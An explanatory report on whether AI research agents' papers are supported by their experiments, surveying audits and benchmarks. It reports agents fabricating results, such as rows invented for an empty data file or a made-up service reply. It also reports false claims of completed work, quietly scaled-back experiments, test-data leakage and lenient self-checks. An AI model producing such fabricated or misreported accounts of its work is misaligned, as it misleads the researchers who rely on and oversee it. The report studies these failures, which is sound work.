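# Checking whether the conclusions of AI-generated research papers follow from their experiments

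## From experiment to conclusion in an AI-written paper

An AI research agent uses a language model to plan experiments, run them and write up the results as a scientific paper, with little or no human help. Most of these agents do research on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory. The claims in the finished paper range from a single accuracy figure to a general conclusion about why a method works. This report is about whether those claims follow from the experiments the agent ran.

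Readers take much of this on trust when the author is human. An AI agent works in files, so anyone who has the files can check. The files include the agent's artifacts (code, settings, result files, logs) and often a trace, the step-by-step record of its commands, their outputs and its written reasoning. But according to *Beyond the Text* (2026), evaluations of research agents have mostly measured whether the agent completes the workflow and how good its papers look, with limited attention to whether the code and experimental evidence support the claims.

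### How an agent produces a paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist in August 2024. It was the first system to cover the whole process from idea to manuscript. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) start the system from a template, which contains a small program that already trains a model, a plotting script and an empty paper layout. The language model proposes ideas for changing the program. The system saves each idea in a file with a title, an experiment plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility, and it drops ideas that are too close to published work. The file is useful to a later checker because it was written before any results existed and records what the agent meant to test.

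A coding assistant called Aider then edits the template and runs it. If the program crashes or exceeds its time limit, Aider receives the error and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment, it reads the results, writes notes in the style of a lab journal and revises the plan for the next one, for at most five rounds. The edited code, numerical results, notes and plots stay on disk. Aider writes the paper section by section from the notes and plots, with instructions to use only real results, and a built-in automated reviewer scores the paper. Each paper cost roughly $10 to $15 to produce. Because the notes are the model's own summary of the results, a misreading in them can end up in the paper even though the result file is correct.

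The second version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, April 2025), works without a template. It replaces the single line of experiments with a branching search that tries many variants of a program in parallel. The search has four stages: get a minimal prototype working, tune its settings, carry out the main experiments, and run ablations, which remove or change one component to see how much it contributes. For each variant, or node, the system records the script, the plan in words, any error message, the running time, the scores, the figures, and the comments of the models that inspected them. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from it. The system also repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds (starting numbers for a program's random choices, which shift the score a little from run to run) and computes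 the mean and standard deviation.

A search produces many nodes, and a four-page workshop paper has room for only a few, so some selection is unavoidable. Choosing which results to report after seeing how they came out is called post-hoc selection, and it makes a method look better than it is when readers don't know about it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that the internal scoring in both The AI Scientist-v2 and a rival system, Agent Laboratory, had access to results on the test data.

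Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, starts with a human's idea and divides the work among language-model agents. A "PhD" agent collects literature and agrees on a plan with a "Postdoc" agent, two engineer agents prepare the data, and a module called mle-solver writes and revises the experiment code. The module keeps a pool of the best programs, which a language model scores from 0 to 1 for how well the code and output match the plan. The PhD and Postdoc agents then discuss the results until they agree on an interpretation that could contribute to "a compelling academic paper". This is an odd stopping rule, because the results may not support a compelling interpretation. The system can run alone or in a co-pilot mode, where a person reviews each step and can send it back.

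Later systems keep much the same sequence. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) runs paper generation as a set of skills inside an ordinary coding assistant. FARS, one of the systems in the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. The systems differ a good deal in the material they leave behind. The tables of another survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), list code, prompts, seeds and traces for the first AI Scientist, code, prompts and traces for the second, and only code for at least one other system.

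### The paper that passed peer review

Sakana AI tested the second version on real reviewers at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collects negative and unexpected results. With the organisers' consent, the team placed three AI-written papers among 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short.

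"Accepted" is a slight overstatement. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers skipped the meta-review, where they make the final decision. Sakana AI grants in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that a meta-reviewer could in theory still have rejected the paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the Nature article that covers both versions of the system, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers thought acceptance very likely. The article gives acceptance rates of 70% for the workshop and 32% for the main conference.

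Yamada and colleagues themselves picked three ideas out of about forty, ran the whole pipeline several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each batch. According to the Nature article, one of their criteria was that the code correctly implemented the idea. Nobody edited the text, code or results of a chosen paper. The exercise showed that the system could produce one paper of this standard, but the team say they did not measure how often it does so. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, put the cost at about $140 and the time at under 15 hours.

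The successful paper reported a negative result. The agent had added a penalty to a network's training to discourage large changes between successive internal representations, hoping that the network would cope better with new combinations of familiar parts, but it found no significant benefit. When Yamada and colleagues went through the paper and its code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, which could seriously distort the scores. One figure contradicted the text. The description of the method could also easily mislead a reader into thinking that the penalty acted on the network's hidden states, when the code applied it to the input embeddings, an earlier layer. The reviewer who gave the 7 made this mistake when summarising the paper. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap, which the team found when they examined the code.

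### Four links

For a conclusion to rest on an experiment, four things have to hold.

1. The number in the paper matches the record.
2. The method described in the paper matches the code.
3. The reported results fairly represent all the runs.
4. The explanation and the scope go no further than the results.

A paper can pass any one of these and fail the others. Lu and colleagues' close reading of a paper from the first AI Scientist is a good example. That system ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The agent split the noise-removing network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and tested it on four small two-dimensional datasets.

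The developers checked the main results table against the logs and found every number correct, including the rounding. But the same paper says the experiments ran on V100 graphics chips, when they ran on H100s and the agent had no way of knowing which were used. More seriously, an early version was always instructed to include ablation studies, and when the agent had not run any, it sometimes invented the whole table. Reporting a result that no experiment produced is called fabrication. Misattribution, which may be more common, is reporting a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), 47 of 53 unsupported numbers in a hand-labelled sample did exist in the agent's files, but in the wrong place. Catching such errors requires provenance, a record of the run, metric and data that produced each result.

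**Method.** The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. The code enlarges the input from two dimensions to four but then passes on only the first two, so the enlargement has no effect. The scores are real, but they come from a different method than the one the paper describes. The data can also differ from the paper's description. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested occasionally made up a synthetic dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without documenting it in the paper. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, which describes that study, the final report still named the original dataset.

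**Selection.** The diffusion paper did well here, more or less by accident, because it included results for every experiment the agent ran. Lu and colleagues count this among its flaws, since papers do not normally present intermediate results, but it is very useful to anyone checking selection.

The agent described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure and the result had therefore got worse. A subtler problem is that the paper attributed the method's success to the separation of global from local features. The developers suspected that the network was behaving like a mixture of experts, a design in which several subnetworks share the work and a gate weighs their outputs, and they wanted more rigorous investigation before accepting the paper's explanation. Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more broadly, more causally or with more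 certainty than the evidence allows. The workshop paper's title refers to neural networks in general, and reviewers objected that the agent had evaluated the penalty on only one type, the LSTM.

The developers chose this one paper and assessed it themselves, so their reading doesn't give a failure rate. Outside researchers have since evaluated the system independently. The example does show that each link between experiment and conclusion needs its own evidence. The result files are enough to check the numbers, and the code is enough to check the method. Checking how results were selected requires a list of all the runs, including the abandoned ones. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the results requires a person or an AI system to judge what the experiment, as designed, could have revealed.

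### A worked example

Suppose an agent compares a new method A with an existing baseline B on one image dataset, running each with five random seeds. Each run's score is the percentage of images classified correctly.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 81 | 83 | 80 | 84 | 82 | 82.0 |
| Baseline B | 80 | 82 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 81.4 |

The agent then writes, "Method A scores four points higher than the baseline (84 against 80) because it filters noisy labels, and this holds for image tasks in general." Noisy labels are wrong answers in the training data.

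The means differ by 0.6 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the scores move when only the seed changes. The usual measure of spread, the sample variance, is 2.5 for A and 1.3 for B. Dividing each by the number of runs, adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference:

√(2.5/5 + 1.3/5) = √0.76 ≈ 0.87

The standard error is roughly how far the measured difference would typically be from the true one if the whole comparison were repeated with fresh seeds. The observed gain is about 0.7 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +2.6 points, so the data are compatible with A being somewhat worse than B. If each seed fixes the same random choices for both methods, comparing them seed by seed is fairer. A scores one point higher than B on four seeds and one point lower on the other, and the standard error falls to 0.4. The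 gain is then 1.5 standard errors, well below the 2.8 needed to pass the conventional 5% test with five pairs.

In the sentence, "four points (84 against 80)" compares A's best run with B's worst. Both numbers are in the result files, so a tool that only looks for them there would pass the sentence. But link 3 breaks because they do not fairly represent the ten runs. Comparing A's worst run with B's best would have shown a three-point loss for A. If the agent had put 84 and 80 in a table column headed "mean over five seeds", link 1 would have broken too, because results from single runs would have been labeled as means.

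"Because it filters noisy labels" breaks link 4. No run compares A with and without its filter, so even a solid gain could have come from another part of the method. Link 2 would also break if the agent set the filter's threshold so that it never removes an example. The paper would then describe a filter that does nothing, and readers could find this out only from the code. "On image tasks in general" also breaks link 4, because it covers all image tasks and the agent used one dataset.

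The runs show only that A averaged 82.0 and B averaged 81.4 on this dataset over five seeds, a difference that the choice of seed alone could explain.

### Supported, true and important

A conclusion is supported if the available evidence justifies it, but it may still be false. An agent can do everything right and still draw five random seeds that happen to favor its method, or use a dataset with a defect nobody has noticed. An unsupported conclusion may also be true. Method A might turn out to be four points better in a trial with a thousand runs, but the agent's claim would still have been unjustified when it was written. Checking the four links shows whether a conclusion is supported, but finding out whether it is true usually takes new experiments.

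A claim's importance is separate from how well the experiments support it. A flawless comparison on a toy dataset may interest nobody. Reviewers' forms score the two separately. In Schmidgall and colleagues' study, human reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's autonomous papers an average of 1.9 out of 4 for soundness, meaning how robust the claims are, and 2.3 out of 4 for significance. A single overall score combines these, so it may rise because of a better topic or smoother prose even when the claims are no better supported.

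### How to measure a checker

The checker may be a person, a program or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades a paper or its artifacts against stated criteria. In a paper-only review the checker sees only the manuscript, while in an artifact audit it compares the manuscript with the code, result files and logs. The same few measures of the checker's performance apply to both.

Imagine 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. A checker flags 25 claims, and 15 of those really are unsupported. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the unsupported claims that it found, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. A checker can buy recall by flagging everything, or precision by flagging only the most blatant case, so researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1:

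F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.67. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. A checker that never flags anything would be 80% accurate on these 100 claims but useless. Lu and colleagues report a similar case in their tests of automated reviewing on past conference papers. A rule that rejects every paper has an accuracy of 0.65, because most of the papers were rejected, and an F1 of 0.00, because it accepts none of the papers that deserved acceptance.

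All of these measures need an answer key, which for claims in papers is normally human judgement. Researchers therefore have two people label the same items independently and report how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, particularly when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Beyond fabrication*, two annotators sorted 48 claims under four labels and agreed on 93.8% of them, for a kappa of 0.89, which implies that they would have agreed on a little over 40% by chance. In an earlier trial, one annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the original labels and matched only 75% of them, for a kappa of 0.56. Every change was to "wrong source", the label for misattributed numbers, which suggests that misattribution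 is easy to miss on a first pass, even for someone looking for it.

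## Audits of complete papers and how often they fail

The first independent counts of failures date from 2025 and cover models that are now old. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first AI Scientist on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They gave it a small program that recommends films and asked for ways to save energy. The system worked on twelve ideas, two of which the team had supplied. Five failed because the system couldn't fix its own coding errors. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

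Some of the conclusions didn't follow from the experiments. One manuscript was about cross-validation, which tests a model on several different slices, or folds, of the data. The system was supposed to compare the standard version, which has a fixed number of folds, with an energy-saving version that adjusts the number. The plan was to try two, three, four and five folds, but the system left the setting at two throughout and never reran the standard version. The manuscript still reported that the energy-saving version was superior, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can save energy but can't improve performance. Another manuscript claimed that its algorithm was energy-efficient because training time had dropped from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up. The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but identified none of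 these problems. Seven manuscripts from one template and one dataset are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an experiment can run without crashing and still fail to test the claim.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported a higher figure three months later in *MLR-Bench*. They drew 201 research topics from conference workshops and, for the experimental stage, tested the coding agent Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten of them. The agent produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. In a recurring pattern, the code failed to run and the agent filled in plausible results and continued. I would not rely on the exact number, because ten tasks is a small sample and the 80% includes invalid results that were not fabricated.

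### Tasks with no honest way to finish

The agents in MLR-Bench invented results after something had gone wrong. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) builds a problem into every task. For example, the data file is empty, or the task requires an online service for which the agent has no key. The only correct response is to stop and explain. The 33 tasks cover eleven kinds of trap, each in three scientific settings. Seven models attempted every task in a plain agent without extra safeguards, for a total of 231 runs.

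The headline figure of 34.2% of runs with an integrity problem combines two verdicts. Human annotators found misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%) and marked about 43 others as "Flawed", which the benchmark defines as methodologically poor but without misconduct. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct on one of 33 tasks, and Kimi 2.5 Pro on twelve.

Failure rates also depended on the type of trap. No model failed the tasks where it could cheat by tuning on test data or reporting only the favorable metrics. This may be because some of these tasks, such as training a classifier and reporting its test accuracy, look possible to finish honestly, whatever their designers intended. Models did much worse when an essential input was missing. In one run, Claude received a file with nine column headings and no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings for machines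 that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another, Qwen had no key for the service it was told to use, so it invented the service's reply, including a message ID and usage statistics. An auditor who checked only that a file matching the paper existed would have missed these fabrications.

Yang and colleagues then tested how much of this came from their instructions, which forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. They ran the missing-data tasks 63 times with those instructions and 63 times without. Agents completed the task with synthetic data about as often either way, in 36 runs with the instructions and 35 without, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 13 runs with the instructions to 2 without.

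Disclosing a limitation doesn't necessarily correct the conclusion. Agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. Yang and colleagues labeled the runs themselves and did not measure how well annotators agreed. Because every task is a trap, the rates can't be generalized to ordinary research, where an agent usually has some real data to report.

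### Accurate records, unsupported conclusions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. They then asked the original authors to review the agent's paper. They call this a shadow evaluation and did it for two questions. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source framework called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for graphics chips.

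The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent tried a handful of warning signals taken from inside the model. None worked well, and the agent then argued that no signal of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of proof by example.

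Yet the records seem to have been in good order. Kirgis and colleagues went through the raw model calls and all the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The agents even dropped marketable claims when a stronger test went against them. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected cherry-picking. (The reviewer of the other paper, David Africa, did think that its results looked like the product of choices made after the fact, so the question of selection isn't quite closed.)

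The papers failed mostly at the last step, from results to conclusion. Each agent could consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF. For the data-shift paper, the reviewer warned that a null result on six hand-designed statistics does not establish that no advantage exists, which is almost exactly Nguyen's criticism. But the agents tended to respond to such objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment. The resulting papers were so hedged that Africa had trouble telling what the agent had done and found.

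A rerun of the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, had a similar result. The agent registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding honestly, but its experiments were too small to support much. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the core team also disclose that they are publicly skeptical that AI will soon automate its own development. I doubt that this explains their criticism of the leap from six signals failing to no signal being possible, since anyone can check that leap. But two questions are too few to estimate how often such papers fail.

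### 135 papers on 15 open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, provides the best available estimates of how often AI-generated papers fail. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own computational papers. Their proposals gave the benchmark 15 research directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. For some, the task is to develop a better method. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and the agent has to work out for itself what experiment would answer the question.

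Nine agents attempted all 15 directions. Each received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification of what the follow-up had to achieve and how the agent had to conduct itself. The specification stated all the grading criteria. The agents had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it and had it check whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds.

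The agent had to hand in a paper, the code and the logs. The grading covers three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the work is free of fabrication and unverifiable claims, so that, for example, every number in the paper traces to a log entry.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and required records are all there.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the standard that the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

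A paper can fail on sufficiency even if its conclusions follow from its experiments. For example, a direction may require a method to be twice as fast as its predecessors, and a paper that honestly reports missing that target fails. The integrity condition is closest to the subject of this report.

Each condition consists of yes-or-no items, a list known as a rubric. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and the specifications, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The AI judge was GPT-6-Astra, with access to the code and logs, so this is an artifact audit. It graded every paper four times. An item counts as passed if at least three of the four gradings pass it, and a two-two tie counts as a failure. For each condition, the score is

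p = items passed / items in the rubric

Strict grading requires a paper to pass every item (p = 1). Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading that requires p ≥ 0.9.

No paper met all three conditions under strict grading, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. These are the integrity results by agent:

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every item (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% (of 15) |
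|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top three and the rest is much larger than any difference within either group. It also seems to reflect fairly recent progress, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 90% of items and Opus 5 about 60%, on the same problems and with the same judge. This comparison is a much better guide to the trend than failure rates from different studies, which were four of seven manuscripts in early 2025, 80% of cases later that year and 84% of papers in 2026. Those rates aren't evidence that agents are getting worse, because the three studies set different tasks and counted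 different things as failures.

Only one paper, by GPT-6-Astra, was complete under strict grading, and it also passed on integrity. The main obstacle was that some 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs or a training log for each random seed. Any check for post-hoc selection depends on such records. Under the looser grading, 12 papers passed on sufficiency: four by GPT-6-Astra, three each by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and two by Claude Fable 5.

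### What went wrong in the 114 papers

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven categories, and a paper can appear in several. The table separates the three agents that had at least one pass from the six that had none.

| Integrity failure | All 135 papers | Top three agents (45 papers) | Other six agents (90 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | 10 | 80 |
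| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | 8 | 77 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | 7 | 61 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Hard-coding, which means writing a result into the program instead of computing it, is about as close to plain fabrication as any of the categories. It appeared in two papers. In this set, at least, the agents mostly ran real experiments and then described them wrongly.

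Counts like these depend partly on how many items the rubric devotes to each kind of failure. The re-analysis in *Beyond fabrication* avoids this by calculating a failure rate for each type of item. Papers failed 52% of the items on whether the paper matches the code, 38% of those on whether numbers trace to their source, 32% on disclosure of what the agent had held fixed, 27% on adherence to the method stated in advance and 26% on claims about what the agent had run. They almost never failed items aimed at overt cheating, with rates of 1% for hard-coded values, 1% for the use of outside code and 0% for passing off a replication as new work. The judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of cases, but it is hard to detect when so many papers lack a record of their abandoned runs.

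The judge's written reasons illustrate typical failures. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described a term in its physical model that the final simulation never applied. The rubric treats all three alike, although the first two errors might not affect the conclusion, while the third could well invalidate it because the paper then reports on a model that nobody simulated.

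The judge flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in only 21 papers, all by agents that passed no papers. I don't think this shows that agents mostly draw fair conclusions despite keeping sloppy records. A judge with a rubric flags only what some item asks about, and a mismatch between a log and a table is far easier to establish than a misleading conclusion. A conclusion that depends on a number the logs contradict is also unsupported, whichever category the judge files it under. On the sufficiency and completeness items, the judge found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 papers, including 8 of GPT-6-Astra's 15. An inadequate explanation may simply be too thin rather than misleading, but a paper with a clean integrity record can still have a weak argument, as in the shadow evaluation. I would conclude from the 21 papers only that openly misleading comparisons were much rarer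 than bad record-keeping.

### Agents checking their own work

These agents had up to five chances to review and fix their work. To find out why that didn't help more, Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 papers. They chose these at random from an earlier set of 105, before the benchmark reached its final size.

In 58 of the 64, they found what they call lenient self-verification. The agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a much broader requirement, or it accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, six and seven, but the script it wrote to launch the experiments included the four families only at setting seven. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the launch script as the list of expected runs. The program reported "41/41" runs complete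 and nothing missing, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this program in later reviews.

The arithmetic was right and all 41 runs existed, but the check couldn't find anything missing from its own list. To do that, it would have had to start from the original plan, which the agent also had on file. Neither the paper nor the checker's output would have given a reader reason for suspicion.

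In 34 traces the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, found that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, the method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three materials meant to show that it transfers. The agent then wrote the paper around these outcomes. Lee and colleagues call this insufficient backtracking. It is a failure to solve the research problem, but it is close to the right behavior for a reader who wants to trust the paper, provided that the paper states the shortfall plainly.

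Finally, in 21 traces the agent scaled back the work without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Human researchers often do this too. It becomes an integrity problem when the paper still describes the original plan, and I suspect a fair number of the false claims of completed work began this way.

Longer running times do not seem to improve integrity. *Beyond fabrication* reports that papers that passed on integrity took a median of 2.3 hours to produce, while those that failed took 9.2 hours, mainly because the weaker agents were slower. The association disappears once the analysis accounts for the agent and the problem.

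### How far to trust the verdicts

Strict grading may set the bar too high, because it can turn a small error rate into a large failure rate. The integrity rubrics contain 2,376 graded items, about 18 per paper. An agent that satisfied each item 95% of the time, with its misses scattered at random, would produce a clean paper only about 40% of the time (0.95 to the 18th power). The looser grading, which forgives one miss in a rubric of 18 items, is a fair test of how much this matters. It raises the number of passing papers from 21 to 31. Claude Opus 5.5 goes from 4 passing papers to 9, but none of the 90 papers from the bottom six agents reached 90%.

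The details of the scoring affect the failure rate more for the best agent, GPT-6-Astra. The seven categories account for at most two of its four failed papers. Ties between gradings, which count as failures, may explain the others, so its real failure rate could be somewhat lower than four in fifteen.

More awkwardly, GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the winner. Lee and colleagues chose it as the judge over Claude Opus 5.5, also a contestant, because it was more consistent. When each model graded the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6-Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong or biased toward the judge's own style.

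Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with human experts. Researchers who wrote the original papers each read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups and listed their flaws. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The experts also listed 133 major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the experts on 83% of those covered. On scientific quality and impact, these figures fell to 75% and 64%.

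This result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle much about the 114 failures. The experts judged success and quality from the papers, whereas the integrity verdicts depend on code and logs. Because the reference is a list of criticisms, the comparison also mainly measures recall, and a judge that failed every item would score very well on that. People would have to check the integrity flags against the files to know how many are right.

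Nobody has yet done that for the whole rubric, although a hand-check of 256 numbers in *Beyond fabrication* covers part of it. The same study did bring in a second judge. It had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers on integrity, with the official instructions and rubric but in different agent software. The sample included papers by all nine agents. These are the average shares of integrity items that each judge failed:

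| Developer of the agent | Papers | GPT-6-Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order. Anthropic's Claude judge also found OpenAI's papers the cleanest, so GPT-6-Astra's lead is unlikely to be the result of a model favoring its own papers. The Claude judge was more lenient with every group, and most lenient with Anthropic's agents. This could be favoritism, but with 30 papers, the difference in leniency between the groups could easily be due to chance.

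The number of passes is much less certain than the order. The Claude judge passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6-Astra passed 6. They disagreed on eight papers, of which Claude alone passed seven and GPT-6-Astra alone passed one. They agreed on 81% of individual integrity items, but most items pass, so much of that agreement could arise by chance, and the kappa is only 0.38. Each judge was far more consistent with itself than with the other, so the disagreement reflects a real difference in standards and not just noise. Nobody has determined which judge's verdicts are closer to a careful human's.

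Claude passed 7 of the 24 sampled papers that GPT-6-Astra failed. If it passed the same share of all 114 failures, about 33 more papers would pass, and around 80 of the 135 would still fail under both judges. The sample wasn't random and left out the papers with the largest files, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure. But it suggests that most of these papers have integrity problems according to both judges, and that the 84% failure rate depends on which judge is used.

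Some of the gap between agents in the ranking may be due to the tools around the model. The agents ran in different software, and the step that checked whether a submission was complete was much more likely to fail to run for some of the Claude-based agents.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as not honest, but the rubric doesn't distinguish deceit from carelessness. It checks whether each statement matches the files, so a paper that reports ten seeds when the agent ran nine fails whatever the cause. In the shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception in support of a better story. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote papers for both audits, with different results. In *Into the Unknown*, all 15 of its papers failed on integrity, and it passed only 65% of the items. In the shadow evaluation, people who read the code and the raw model calls found nothing hidden or misrepresented in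 its two papers. The tasks and the agent software also differed, and Kirgis and colleagues had told their agent to double-check its helpers, which may have prevented some errors.

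## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

The AI judge in Lee and colleagues' audit checked only a handful of the numbers in each paper. An ordinary program is better suited to checking all of them. Psychologists have had simple tools of this kind for about a decade. They built them for papers by human authors, whose data outsiders often can't get, so the tools use only the numbers in the paper.

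### Checks that need only the paper

One such program, statcheck, checks reported p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology papers usually report the p-value beside the two numbers that determine it, a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. statcheck converts the paper to plain text, searches for results in the standard American Psychological Association format, recalculates each p-value from those two numbers and compares it with the reported one.

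Statcheck's comparison allows for rounding. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. A statistic of exactly 2.0 gives p = 0.055, which doesn't match the reported p-value. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and 2.05 gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on eight psychology journals and extracted about 258,000 p-values. Of the 16,695 articles with tests it could read, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. In 12.9%, a mismatch was large enough to turn a significant result into a non-significant one or the reverse. Etemady and Roettger, in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found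 almost the same share, 49%, in thirteen linguistics journals. Such errors seem easy to fix once somebody points them out. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares *Psychological Science* and another journal that began running statcheck during peer review with two similar journals, and links the practice to a steep decline in mismatches.

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) is a test that requires only a calculator. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, the mean is a whole-number total divided by 20. Totals of 69 and 70 give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so a reported mean of 3.48 is impossible. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) searched 260 psychology articles and found 71 with data suitable for the test, of which 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine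 sets, all of which confirmed a reporting error.

The GRIM test depends on whole-number data and a known sample size, as *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses. It rules out fewer means as the sample grows, and with 100 or more answers, every mean with two decimal places is possible. The same arithmetic applies to accuracy figures in machine learning. On a test set of 500 images, each image is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single run can't score 81.3%. On a test set of 10,000 images, every percentage with two decimal places is possible.

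Both tools test whether the numbers in a paper are compatible with each other. When they aren't, a reader can't tell from the paper alone which one is wrong. In an example from Nuijten and colleagues, an author mistypes a test statistic of 12.03 as 1.203, and the correct p-value no longer matches it. Brown and Heathers also point out that an impossible mean contains no information about the true one.

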